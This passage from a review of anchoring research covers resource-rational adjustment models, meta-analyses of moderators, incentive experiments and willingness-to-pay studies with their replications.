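Suppose that r is 0.8, the anchor is 2,000 miles and the person's beliefs centre on 800 miles. For simplicity, treat 800 as the true value and count only the distance between it and the average estimate as error. The first step reduces the error by 240 miles, the second by 192, the seventh by 63 and the eighth by 50. If the effort of a step is as bad for the person as 60 miles of error, seven steps are worth taking and the eighth is not. The average estimate is then about 1,052 miles. If the effort is only as bad as 15 miles of error, 13 steps are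 worth taking, and the average estimate is about 866. Some bias remains in both cases because each step reduces the error by less than the one before but takes the same effort.

According to Epley and Gilovich, people stop adjusting at the first value that seems plausible. In Lieder's model, people settle on a number of adjustment steps that works well on average across the problems they face. So if the anchor is already plausible, Epley and Gilovich's rule would leave the estimate there, but in Lieder's model people would continue adjusting.

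### How well the model fits earlier experiments

To apply the model to published experiments, Lieder and colleagues needed to know what people believe about the quantities without an anchor. They measured the uncertainty of these beliefs in new online samples, then chose the step size and time cost that best reproduced each experiment's published results.

For Jacowitz and Kahneman's 15 questions, the model's average anchoring index was 0.53, compared with 0.48 in the data. For Epley and Gilovich's questions with self-generated anchors, the model moved 80.6% of the way from the anchor to the correct value, compared with 81.0% for people. These averages are close partly because the researchers tuned the model to match them. The model's predictions of which questions would produce more anchoring are better evidence, with correlations of about .6 in both sets, because the researchers did not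 tune the model to individual questions.

The model can also explain why payment seemed to work only with self-generated anchors. People are more certain about the freezing point of vodka than about the population of Chicago. When people have only vague beliefs, the values on either side of their current estimate seem about equally plausible, so extra steps move the estimate back and forth without changing it much. When people know more, or when someone tells them which way to go, extra steps bring them closer to the answer. This explanation agrees with Simmons and colleagues' argument about direction and needs no separate mechanism for experimenter-provided anchors.

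But the fits required very different settings. To reproduce Simmons and colleagues' second study, the model took 5 steps without a prize and 1,000 with one, and it still predicted that the prize would reduce anchoring by 42%, but the actual reduction was 8%. For their third study, it took 188 steps without a prize and 781 with one, each of about a hundredth of a unit. The researchers explain that questions differ in scale and that a few large steps can have the same effect as many small ones. This is reasonable, but it means that we can learn little about what people do from the number of steps in a fitted model.

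The model also reproduced the effects of warnings and cognitive load that Epley and Gilovich had reported. Larger replications have since failed to find either effect with self-generated anchors. These results are weak support for the model because the researchers estimated a separate time cost for each condition, so it could have fitted the absence of an effect just as easily.

### Charging people for time and errors

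In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018), Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman tested the model's central prediction. If people stop adjusting when further thought is no longer worth it, they should adjust less when time is penalized more heavily and more when errors are. Online participants saw a bus timetable, ten actual departure times and the time a passenger reached the stop, then predicted when the passenger would depart. Depending on the condition, they lost points for each second they took, for the size of their error, for both or for neither. The stakes were small, and in the first experiment a perfect prediction earned one cent.

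The first experiment provided no anchor, and its analysis included 24 people. They overestimated short delays and underestimated long ones, which the researchers interpreted as adjusting too little from a self-generated anchor of about 7.5 minutes. In the second experiment, whose analysis included 43 people, participants first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a given time. The table shows how far people moved from their estimated starting point toward the correct answer.

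| Charge for time | Charge for errors | No anchor provided | Anchor provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| No | Yes | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Yes | No | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Both charges had the predicted effect in both experiments. Lieder and colleagues concluded that people adapt their adjustments to the costs of time and error, whoever provides the anchor. They acknowledged that with only two levels of each cost, they could not tell whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking.

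The measure has a more basic problem. The computer drew each departure time at random from a range of plausible times. Even an ideal forecaster could not foresee the draw and would predict something near the middle of the range, overestimating short delays and underestimating long ones. The same pattern in people's predictions therefore does not show that they started from an anchor.

The second experiment could have settled this, because its anchors were known. The low anchor was three minutes after the first bus was due, and the high anchor was three minutes after the second. The buses in the researchers' scenario were 20 minutes apart, so the anchors were too. If people had started from the anchors and covered only about 30% of the distance, their predictions should have been about 14 minutes apart. Average predictions were only about two minutes later after the high anchor, and the estimated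 starting points were about three minutes apart. The experiments show that people take more care when errors are costly and less care when time is costly, but most theories of judgement would predict that.

Time limits should also strengthen anchoring, but the 2025 studies by Röseler and colleagues found no such effect. Smith and Windschitl (2011), in *Biased calculations*, found that a restrictive time limit did strengthen anchoring in a different task, where participants compared the answers to maths problems with anchors and then estimated the answers. However, people with less time to calculate also know less about the answer, so the Bayesian account predicts this result too.

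*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* raises a different problem for the idea that people stop adjusting to save effort. In one of its seven studies, people were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when 6 was the most they could adjust than when the limit was 15. The limit should not matter to someone balancing effort against accuracy, because a person who would have moved 9 units under the higher limit should move 6 under the lower one, which is at least 6 in both cases. People seem to avoid the largest adjustment available because it feels extreme, not because it takes more thought.

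### Noise

The Bayesian formula implies that anything that widens the range of values a person finds plausible should strengthen anchoring. Lee and Morewedge tested a related idea in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (2021). They distinguish anchoring bias, the pull toward the anchor, from judgemental noise, the scatter in people's judgements. On their account, an anchoring effect requires the bias, but noise determines how large the effect is.

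Eleven preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults varied noise by changing the size of the quantity people judged. People's sense of quantity becomes less exact as quantities grow, so it is harder to tell 102 dots from 100 than 12 from 10. Anchoring effects grew with the size of the quantity, both when people counted dots and when they set prices for hotels and doughnuts. Comparisons between relevant and irrelevant anchors showed that noise alone did not produce an effect.

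These results fit the Bayesian formula if larger quantities make people less sure of their own judgement without making the hint less precise. In the Mississippi example, doubling the person's standard deviation to 800 miles would raise w from 0.2 to 0.5. If people expected the experimenter's number to become less precise at the same rate, w would stay at 0.2. A process that stops at the near edge of the plausible range would also leave estimates closer to the anchor when the range is wider. Noise can therefore help predict where anchoring will be strong, but it does not identify what causes it. It is unclear whether the noise in judging a crowd of dots is the same kind of uncertainty as not knowing the height of Everest.

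### Judgements that move away from the anchor

All these models predict that estimates will move toward the anchor or stay where they are. Research on perception has found an illusion in the opposite direction, called repulsion. After deciding on which side of a reference value something lies, people estimate it to be further from that value than it really is. This task is almost the same as the standard anchoring task, but researchers on perception and anchoring had worked largely separately.

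In *Perceptual and Cognitive Judgments Show Both Anchoring and Repulsion*, Spicer, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested perceptual and knowledge-based judgements in two experiments with 200 adults. Anchoring and repulsion both occurred in both kinds of task. People's estimates moved towards distant comparison values and away from nearby ones.

Neither the Bayesian formula nor Lieder's model can produce repulsion in its current form, since both place the average estimate between the anchor and the person's own best guess. Assuming that people stick to their answer to the comparative question might fix this. Suppose a person's beliefs about the length of the Mississippi centre on 800 miles, with a standard deviation of 400, and the person decides that the river is longer than an anchor of 800 miles. If the person then considers only longer values, their average estimate would be about 1,119 miles,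 well away from the anchor. With an anchor of 2,000 miles, almost everyone with these beliefs would answer "shorter", which rules out very little, so the hint would still pull the estimate toward the anchor.

This remedy predicts that the estimates of people who answer "longer" and people who answer "shorter" to the same nearby anchor will move in opposite directions, so the group average may show no effect. Most anchoring experiments would miss repulsion for this reason and because experimenters usually choose anchors far from what people would have guessed.

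## What makes the effect larger or smaller

Theories of anchoring make different predictions about which conditions strengthen or weaken the effect. Experimenters have tested dozens of these conditions, called moderators, mostly one at a time and in small samples. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, statistically combines the results of many studies. It covers 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of which compare a high anchor with a low one.

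The average effect is g = 0.825 (Hedges's g is the standardised effect size d with a small correction for small samples). If answers follow a bell-shaped curve, the average person who sees a high anchor gives a higher estimate than about 80% of the people who see a low one. The 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 0.765 to 0.884, but it describes only the uncertainty about the average. Results differ much more from study to study, and an estimated 93.73% of that variation is beyond what chance would produce (I²). The average is therefore a poor predictor of how strongly a particular anchor will affect a particular judgement.

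Journals publish significant results more readily than null ones, which inflates the averages in meta-analyses. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the effect remained large after they corrected for it. An earlier version of their paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, describes the reduction as small. The Many Labs project, which reported all its results, found effects larger than Schley and Weingarten's average on each of its four anchoring questions. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) combines raw data from 96 studies with 21,359 participants, including some unpublished studies. The size of the effect did not differ between published and unpublished studies, or between preregistered and other studies.

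Publication bias is a bigger threat to claims about moderators, because a study that finds some condition changes anchoring may be easier to publish than one that finds no difference. This may explain why the published effect of incidental anchors nearly disappeared in a large replication.

### Varying many conditions in one experiment

The meta-analysis found smaller effects, or none, when the anchor was incidental, random or on a different dimension from the estimate. It also found smaller effects, or none, when participants had incentives, when experimenters tried to reduce the bias, and when the anchor came with information about whether the answer was higher or lower.

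These comparisons are between studies, which differ in many ways at once. Economists might, for example, pay participants and use dice rolls as anchors more often than psychologists do. If dice rolls produce smaller effects, paid studies would then show smaller effects even if payment did nothing. Meta-analysts can adjust only for the differences they have recorded.

Baribault, Donkin and colleagues (2018), in *Metastudies for robust tests of theory*, proposed a way around this problem. A researcher lists the features of an experiment that could reasonably vary, such as the stimuli, wording or timing, and a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each. This produces many very small experiments with different combinations of features. None is informative alone, but a statistical model pools them to estimate how much each feature changes the effect. Because the features are combined at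 random, payment is not systematically paired with dice rolls.

Schley and Weingarten applied this idea to experimenter-provided anchors in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people. The table compares its results with those of the meta-analysis. The entry on knowledge in the first column of results comes from the earlier version of the paper.

| Condition | Effect in the meta-analysis | Effect in the metastudy |
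|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Smaller or absent | Little or no change |
| Information about which way the answer lies | Smaller or absent | Little or no change |
| Attempts to reduce the bias | Smaller or absent | Smaller |
| Anchor from a different dimension | Smaller or absent | Smaller |
| Greater knowledge | Smaller or absent | Smaller |

The metastudy also found that more extreme anchors and cognitive load increased anchoring. Using a more precise anchor (for example, 5,012 instead of 5,000) or putting a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference. Exploratory analyses suggested that the two most important conditions are how extreme an anchor is and how diagnostic it is, meaning how informative it seems about the answer.

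A finding of "little or no change" does not rule out modest effects. If each participant gave one estimate and half of them could earn a bonus, there would be about 492 people in each combination of bonus and anchor. The experiment could then easily miss a change of 0.1 or 0.15 in d, which is up to about a fifth of the average effect. Several estimates per person would improve the precision.

The metastudy disagrees with an earlier, smaller meta-analysis about extreme anchors. *The Anchoring Effect* (Townson, 2019), a dissertation at Michigan State University, combined 84 effect sizes from 9,813 people and found an average correlation of .40 between anchors and estimates, equivalent to a d of 0.88. The correlation was slightly weaker with extreme anchors (.42 in 10 studies) than with plausible ones (.47 in 17), but the difference was not statistically significant. The studies with extreme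 anchors also asked different questions, so the metastudy's randomised comparison is better evidence. Its result does not contradict the finding that very extreme anchors lower the anchoring index, because the index depends on the distance between the anchors. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop adjusting at the near edge of their plausible range, because then the anchor's distance outside that range should not matter.

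Studies may disagree about the effect of telling people the direction partly because they measure anchoring differently. In Simmons and colleagues' experiment, telling people whether the true answer was above or below the anchor lowered the anchoring index. But if this information reduces the spread of estimates in about the same proportion as the shift caused by the anchor, d will stay about the same.

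Schley and Weingarten think their results best fit insufficient adjustment and the noise account. They see less support for selective accessibility and for the "attitudinal" view, which treats an anchor like a persuasive message. The result for cognitive load shows why. A person busy with a second task has less capacity to adjust and probably makes noisier judgements, and both should strengthen anchoring. If selective accessibility is right, the second task should weaken anchoring, because the person should find it harder to search memory for facts that fit the anchor.

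The evidence on mental capacity is inconsistent. The three replications by Röseler and colleagues found no effect of load, and time pressure had none either. For *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (2022), Frech, Häusser and colleagues telephoned half of their 104 participants between 2:30 and 4:00 in the morning and the other half at the same times in the afternoon, and had them answer 12 anchoring questions online straight away. The people they woke reported feeling much sleepier (5.3 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale) and making less effort. They were no more anchored than the others, whether the anchors came from the experimenters or from the participants themselves. The sample was too small to exclude a slight effect, but if anchoring results from a lack of effort, the effect should have been more than slight.

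### Payment for accuracy

Tversky and Kahneman claimed in 1974 that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring, but they gave no figures, and the evidence since then has been limited. In the Open Anchoring Quest data, only 694 of the 21,359 participants could earn money for accurate estimates. Economists have also objected that the usual payments are too small to make anyone think hard.

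Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), answered this objection by running their experiment in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer students more than a month's income. Each of the 1,236 students worked on two of four types of problem, including anchoring. In the anchoring problems, students first gave the last digit of their phone number. If it was four or lower, they entered the first two digits of their year of birth, and otherwise they entered 100 minus those digits. The anchor was 19 or 20 for some and 80 or 81 for the rest, and students could see that it was arbitrary. They then said, for example, whether light takes more or fewer minutes than this to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave their own estimate between 0 and 100.

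Students were offered either no bonus, 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130) for an estimate within two of the correct answer. The large bonus was slightly more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings. Students offered the large bonus spent an average of 121 seconds on each anchoring question, compared with 98 seconds for those offered the small one, but the anchors affected them just as much. For each extra point in the anchor, estimates rose by 0.49 with no bonus or the small bonus and by 0.51 with the large one. Since the high and low anchors were about 61 points apart, students who saw the high anchor gave estimates about 30 points higher than those who saw the low one.

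The large bonus could have had a modest benefit, since the 95% confidence interval includes a reduction of up to 0.14 from the figure of 0.49. That would be a small return on a hundredfold increase in pay. Enke and colleagues also asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students to forecast the results. On average, the forecasters expected performance across the tasks to improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

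Enke and colleagues overstate their result when they say it rejects Lieder's resource-rational model. If students took 24% more steps because they spent 24% more time, the model would predict a fall in the index from 0.49 to about 0.41, which is well within the margin of error. The experiment is stronger evidence against the general idea that people would overcome anchoring if they cared enough.

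The result also agrees with Simmons and colleagues' argument that payment moves people's estimates further from an anchor only when they know which direction to adjust, since few students would know whether light takes more or less than 80 minutes to reach Jupiter (it takes about 43). The meta-analysis may therefore have found smaller effects in paid studies for some other reason, such as their choice of anchors. The use of random anchors is an obvious possibility, although the students in Nairobi were strongly influenced by numbers they built from their own phone digits.

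### Knowledge and expertise

In the metastudy, participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable showed smaller anchoring effects, which supports the Bayesian prediction that people who know more anchor less. Experimenters cannot randomly assign knowledge as they can bonuses, so this result is a correlation.

Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, found only weak evidence of the same pattern. They asked 78 people general-knowledge questions with anchors, then asked whether each answer had been an estimate or a guess. People who said they had guessed stayed closer to the anchor on two questions, about the height of the Zugspitze (Germany's highest mountain) and the number of sugar cubes in a small bottle of cola. The two groups did not differ reliably on the other questions.

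Meta-analyses disagree about whether expertise strengthens or weakens anchoring. In Townson's, the average correlation between anchors and judgements was .50 in 14 studies of experts, such as judges who passed sentence or estate agents who valued houses, and .38 in 50 studies of people without relevant expertise. Townson concluded that expertise strengthens anchoring. Orr and Guthrie's meta-analysis of 16 negotiation studies, *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, had concluded that expertise weakens it. Townson replies that Orr and Guthrie did not state which statistical test they used, and that the difference they found could be due to chance.

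There are good reasons to doubt that experts are more easily swayed. A correlation, like d, is larger when answers scatter less, and experts tend to agree with one another more than amateurs do. Converted to d, Townson's averages are about 1.17 for experts and 0.82 for amateurs, as one would expect if an anchor moved both groups by the same amount and the experts' answers were 30% less scattered. The studies of experts were also smaller, with 54 people on average compared with 131 in the studies of amateurs, and small studies are more prone to publication bias. The two groups also mostly answered different questions.

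Expertise in a field is also different from knowing an answer. Someone who knows the height of the Zugspitze doesn't need to estimate it, but no amount of experience can teach a judge the correct sentence for a crime, because no correct figure exists. An expert may also see more relevance in a number. Townson found support for this in studies of legal decisions, where the correlation between anchors and people's judgements was .47 for anchors that came with a meaningful explanation and .31 for plainly irrelevant ones. These averages come from only four and six studies, respectively. The evidence does show that expertise doesn't make people immune to anchoring.

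### Why it is hard to say who is susceptible

Researchers have linked anchoring to intelligence, narcissism, autistic tendencies and the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The leading theories allow for such links, since people may differ in how far they adjust from the anchor or in how readily one thought brings up another. Testing for these links requires a score for each person, which the standard task does not provide.

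A common solution is to measure how far the person got from the anchor toward the truth:

score = (estimate − anchor) ÷ (true value − anchor)

The Zugspitze is 2,962 metres high, and Weber and Röseler used a low anchor of 1,646 metres. Someone who answers 2,300 gets a score of 654 ÷ 1,316, or about 0.5, which looks like a strong anchoring effect. But this person may always have thought the mountain was 2,300 metres high, in which case the anchor had no effect. The score therefore can't be used to separate the effect of the anchor from an error the person already held.

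If some people are more susceptible to anchoring than others, the difference should at least show up on more than one question. Röseler and colleagues checked this in their 2024 analysis of raw data from 41 studies, in which 9,825 people had each answered several anchoring questions. They calculated the score described above and three variants of it. The average correlation between a person's scores on different questions was .126, and only 33 of the 146 correlations were above .3, a common minimum for a usable measure.

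Adding questions makes a score more reliable because chance variation on single questions averages out. The median test in these studies had six questions. With a correlation of .126 between questions, its reliability would be about .46, where 1 is perfect and .7 is often the minimum for research. Reaching .7 would take about 16 questions. Weber and Röseler designed a study to measure reliability and used 17 questions. Three of their four scores had no reliability, and the fourth had .15. With 78 people, these figures are imprecise, but they are far below .7.

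Some studies did produce reliable scores, but Röseler and colleagues found that these usually tracked how large a person's estimates were in general, so most did not measure susceptibility to anchoring. If every anchor in a test is too high, people who habitually give large numbers will stay close to the anchors and appear susceptible. The highest correlation in the collection, .93, came from one of Lee and Morewedge's experiments, in which people priced three hotels at once with the same anchor. This consistency may show little more than that people gave similar prices for similar hotels.

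An unreliable score weakens every correlation with other measures. Suppose that the true correlation between intelligence and susceptibility to anchoring is .30, and that the intelligence test has a reliability of .90 and the anchoring score .15. The expected observed correlation is then .30 × √(.90 × .15), or about .11. Detecting it with reasonable certainty would take roughly 650 people, but the median study in the collection had 151. Studies of that size will mostly find nothing, and the few that find something will exaggerate it, which would explain why results in this literature conflict. An earlier meta-analysis by Röseler found that the average correlations between susceptibility to anchoring and the Big Five, cognitive ability, cognitive reflection and self-control were all about zero.

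These failures do not prove that everyone is equally susceptible, because measures this poor could miss a real link. But the evidence does not currently support the claim that intelligent or agreeable people anchor less. The strength of the effect may be part of the problem. If an anchor moves nearly everyone by a similar amount, the difference between groups given different anchors will be large, but there will be very little difference in susceptibility between individuals to measure.

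### Remedies

Warning people about anchoring does little to reduce it. Weber and Röseler explained the effect to their participants before the quiz and asked them not to let the anchors influence them. The anchors still had a significant effect on 14 of the 17 questions, with d between 0.46 and 1.67. Everybody received the warning, so the study cannot show whether the effects would otherwise have been larger. However, the replications of the forewarning experiment, which did include a group without a warning, found no reliable benefit.

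Giving people something specific to think about works better. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested a strategy called "consider the opposite", in which people look for reasons why the anchor is inappropriate. In its first study, experts estimated a price in a real-world setting, and those who listed arguments against the anchor were less influenced by it. Townson lists correlations between anchor and estimate of .64 and .26 for two groups of 30 experts from this study, presumably those without and with the arguments. These correspond to d values of about 1.7 and 0.5. The reduction is large, but by a rough calculation it falls just short of significance with groups of 30. Chapman and Johnson's prompts, which asked students for a reason against the anchor, had a similar effect.

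In the second study, Mussweiler and colleagues found that the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite are additive. The opposing arguments push the estimate the other way but leave the anchor's effect in place. If a high anchor raises an estimate by 500 marks and thinking of the car's faults lowers it by 300, the estimate is still 200 marks too high. If the faults lower it by 700, it is 200 too low. How well the strategy works therefore depends on how closely the effect of the arguments happens to match the size of the bias. It also requires people to notice the anchor and argue against that particular number. Mussweiler and colleagues told participants what to consider for the question at hand, and did not test whether people who learn the strategy as a general habit would remember to use it.

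Another common suggestion is to write down an estimate before looking at anyone else's number. Studies of advice use a similar procedure, in which participants make an estimate, receive a number as advice, and may then revise. People differ reliably in how far they move toward the advice. As Röseler and colleagues point out, though, the first estimate probably acts as an anchor too, so people who barely move may be resisting the advice or stuck on their own number. Even with this reliable measure, the link with personality is tiny. One large analysis found a correlation of −.11 between reliance on advice and agency, the tendency to be assertive and independent.

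This procedure does not show how much a first estimate protects people, because it does not compare them with people who saw the number before forming a view. Making an estimate first still makes sense for someone with relevant knowledge, since a number seen later cannot have influenced an estimate already written down. For someone who knows almost nothing about the subject, the first estimate is a guess and may have started from some other number.

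## Prices and willingness to pay

A buyer's willingness to pay is the highest price at which they would buy something. Buyers can't look this price up as they could the height of a mountain, but economists usually assume that they have a fairly stable idea of it. If arbitrary numbers can change it, the demand that economists measure may partly reflect numbers that buyers happened to see.

### Social security numbers as prices

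Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested anchoring on willingness to pay with 55 MBA students at the first meeting of a market research course. They showed the students six products with an average retail price of about $70, without mentioning their prices. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into dollars, so 25 became $25. For each product, students said whether they would buy it at that price and then stated the most they would pay. The table compares the average maximum prices stated by the students with the lowest and highest digits.

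| Product | Lowest fifth of digits | Highest fifth of digits | Correlation between digits and price, all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | .42 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | .52 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | .33 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | .33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | .32 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | .42 |

The students with the highest digits offered between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much as those with the lowest, depending on the product. Each average in the table comes from about 11 people, but the correlations use all 55 students and were statistically significant for every product. If the digits were evenly spread, the two groups' anchors were about $80 apart, so the gap in prices was about half the gap in anchors for the keyboard and about a seventh of it for the chocolates.

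The students had a reason to answer honestly because some of the purchases were real. Ariely and colleagues used a procedure devised by the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. After a student states a maximum price, the experimenter draws a price at random. If the random price is below the maximum, the student buys the product at that price. If it is above, there is no sale. The stated maximum therefore determines whether the student buys, but not the price.

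Someone who values a keyboard at $30 does best to state $30. If they state $20 and the random price is $25, they miss a purchase that would have left them $5 better off. If they state $40 and the random price is $35, they pay $5 more than the keyboard is worth to them. The incentive to state true values was weak, though, because the researchers carried out a decision for only six students, one for each product. For some of these students, they used the earlier yes or no to the anchor price instead of the stated price.

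### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

The digits strongly influenced the prices, but more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues called this combination of arbitrary prices and consistent rankings "coherent arbitrariness".

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people have only a range of acceptable prices for a product, such as $5 to $30 for an average wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. When the price falls inside that range, people are unsure whether to buy, so an irrelevant number can tip the decision. But someone who agrees to pay $25 for the average wine has to value the rare one at more than $25 to be consistent. The later prices make sense relative to the first, even though the first was largely arbitrary. An economist who studied only the later choices would see an ordinary demand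 curve and might conclude that it came from stable preferences.

Students might have been unsure about the wine's quality or its price in the shops, and treated the anchor as a clue. The next experiments therefore used an experience that people could sample in full and that has no market price. Participants heard a high-pitched scream through headphones and named the smallest payment for which they would listen again. In the first of these experiments, some of the 132 participants had just said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others had answered the same question for 50 cents, and the rest had considered no price. Over nine trials, they asked for an average of 40 cents after the low anchor, 60 cents after the high one and 44 cents without an anchor. All three groups wanted more money for longer sounds, and the gaps between them did not shrink with experience.

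Competition did not remove the effect either. In another experiment, groups of six to eight students bid for the chance to earn money by listening to a sound. The three lowest bidders heard the sound and received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. Bids within each group became more alike over time, but groups that had considered $1 did not converge with groups that had considered 10 cents. The $1 groups earned an average of 59 cents per sound, compared with 8 cents for the 10-cent groups.

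In another experiment, students considered a different anchor before each of three sounds. Some saw 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and others saw the reverse. For the last sound, the students who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents, although they had just considered 90. Those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63, although they had just considered 10. The first anchor mattered more than the latest one, as one would expect if people try to stay consistent with their first price. If they had treated each anchor as an equally good hint, the order should not have mattered.

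The researchers also tested whether an anchor changes how unpleasant the sound seems. In an experiment with longer sounds and stakes ten times as high, students with low social security digits asked for an average of $3.55, and students with high digits asked for $5.76. The students then ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and their rankings did not depend on the digits. The anchor seems to have changed the price they put on the noise but not their opinion of it, as the scale distortion account predicts. However, a ranking of eleven events is coarse and could miss a small change.

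### Replications

Bergman, Ellingsen, Johannesson and Svensson (2010) repeated the product experiment, again with six goods and the last two digits of social security numbers. They found a smaller anchoring effect. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) put the correlation in their experiment at about .27 in *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis of such experiments.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, changed more of the original procedure. They tested UCLA students in a laboratory and used a spreadsheet program to generate each student's number, partly because students in a pilot study had been uneasy about revealing their social security digits. In the first experiment, 79 students named the lowest price at which they would sell each of six goods. Only the prices for a financial calculator correlated significantly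 with the random number (.21). In the second experiment, 78 students stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students with the lowest numbers offered an average of $30.70 and those with the highest offered $28.31, compared with about $16 and $56 in the original study.

The MBA students had learned about the pricing procedure from their teacher, so Fudenberg and colleagues explained it to their own participants. Removing the explanation in a third experiment made little difference. In a fourth, 108 students priced simple lotteries, such as an even chance of winning $100 or nothing, and the largest correlation for any lottery was .08. Fudenberg and colleagues still concluded that anchoring is real but small, because in the first experiment students with the highest numbers asked higher prices for all six goods than students with the lowest. This is weak evidence, because the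 same students priced all six goods, and those who generally ask for high prices would do so for each one.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the first experiment with the unpleasant sound and found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about .13 in the replication, compared with about .42 in the original. The replication's confidence interval runs from about −.10 to .35, so it does not rule out a modest effect.

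Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) set out to test whether an auction would reduce anchoring. Participants first said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for an amount between €0 and €9.90, determined by rolling two dice. They then took part in an auction and finally stated the lowest amount they would accept. The dice had no effect on the prices, so the study could not show whether an auction reduces anchoring.

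### Buying, selling and the source of the number

Two explanations for the mixed results are that people are easier to anchor when they buy than when they sell, and that identity numbers anchor people more strongly than numbers they know to be random. The table lists the experiments by whether people bought or sold and by the type of number used. It includes Simonson and Drolet (2004), which also used social security digits.

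| Experiment | Task | Source of the anchor | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, products | Buying | Social security digits | Large |
| Ariely and colleagues, long sounds | Selling | Social security digits | Large |
| Simonson and Drolet | Buying | Social security digits | Moderate |
| Simonson and Drolet | Selling | Social security digits | None |
| Bergman and colleagues | Buying | Social security digits | Moderate |
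| Fudenberg and colleagues | Buying | Computer | None |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Selling | Computer | None or weak |
| Maniadis and colleagues, sounds | Selling | Price stated by the experimenter | Weak, not significant |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Selling | Dice | None |

(Here, "selling" includes accepting money for an unpleasant experience.)

Simonson and Drolet argued that sellers look to the market price, an objective fact, while buyers must consult their own wishes. This explanation fits their data but not the other results in the table. Ariely and colleagues found large effects when people priced sounds, and Fudenberg and colleagues found none when people bought goods. In Chapman and Johnson's study, students' selling prices for a lottery ticket also followed their social security digits.

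The source of the anchor better predicts which groups showed an effect. Every group in the table that used social security digits showed one, except Simonson and Drolet's sellers, and no group given numbers from a computer or dice showed more than a weak effect. People may suspect that a number is meaningful when an experimenter asks for it or when it is their own. But Chapman and Johnson found that the digits influenced even students who said the number was uninformative.

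The studies also differ in more than the source of the number. Ariely and colleagues tested products in a classroom, while Fudenberg and colleagues worked in a laboratory with different goods and younger students. The experiment by Maniadis and colleagues is also a problem for the idea that the number's source explains the difference, because their anchor was a price chosen by the experimenters and still had little effect. None of these studies tested the idea directly by randomly assigning some people to use identity numbers and others to use dice for the same purchase.

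### The meta-analysis of 53 studies

Li and colleagues combined 53 studies from 24 articles that showed people a number and then asked them for a buying or selling price. The average correlation between the anchor and the price was .29 in a model that assumes one true effect and .27 in a model that allows the effect to differ between studies. A correlation of .27 corresponds to a d of about 0.55, which is about two-thirds of the average effect in Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis of anchoring in general.

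An estimated 88% of the variation in results was beyond what chance would produce. The table shows average correlations for different kinds of study.

| Feature of the study | Average correlation | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor openly random | .21 | 23 |
| Anchor stated without explanation | .28 | 20 |
| Anchor relevant to the product | .42 | 10 |
| Buying | .27 | 36 |
| Selling | .25 | 17 |
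| Laboratory | .20 | 21 |
| Classroom | .31 | 17 |
| Field | .31 | 15 |
| No real transactions | .31 | 31 |
| Some chance of a real transaction | .24 | 14 |
| At least one real decision for everyone | .16 | 8 |

Li and colleagues then compared the features in a single regression, which estimates the effect of each one with the others held constant. Relevant anchors had larger effects than random ones. Anchors in a different unit from the price, such as a tax rate, had smaller effects. Anchors also had smaller effects when people were selling, but this result was borderline and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. The regression cannot show whether identity numbers have larger effects than dice, because Li and colleagues classified social security digits as openly random.

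They also concluded that financial incentives do not matter, because incentives made no reliable difference in the regression. But only eight studies gave every participant a real decision, and the estimate for those studies was too imprecise to rule out that real stakes remove most of the average anchoring effect.

Li and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated the average effect, because small studies with small effects appear to be missing from the literature, though a formal test did not confirm this. One field study of payments for an environmental good, with a correlation above .8, also raises the average. Effects have become smaller in more recent publications. Maniadis co-authored both the meta-analysis and two of the failed replications, so he was not a neutral judge of this literature. But the analysis also contains positive results from large samples, including four studies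 by Yoon and Fong (2019) with correlations between about .24 and .37. Anchoring appears to have a real effect on stated prices, but a much smaller one than the results from the MBA students suggested.

### Customers who choose what to pay

The pricing experiments use an unfamiliar procedure that few shops would use. In *Anchoring in payment*, Jung, Perfecto and Nelson (2016) studied anchoring among customers who spent their own money under "pay what you want" pricing, where each customer chooses the price. They ran 16 field experiments with 21,997 people at a doughnut stand, two museums and online shops that sold bundles of digital media.

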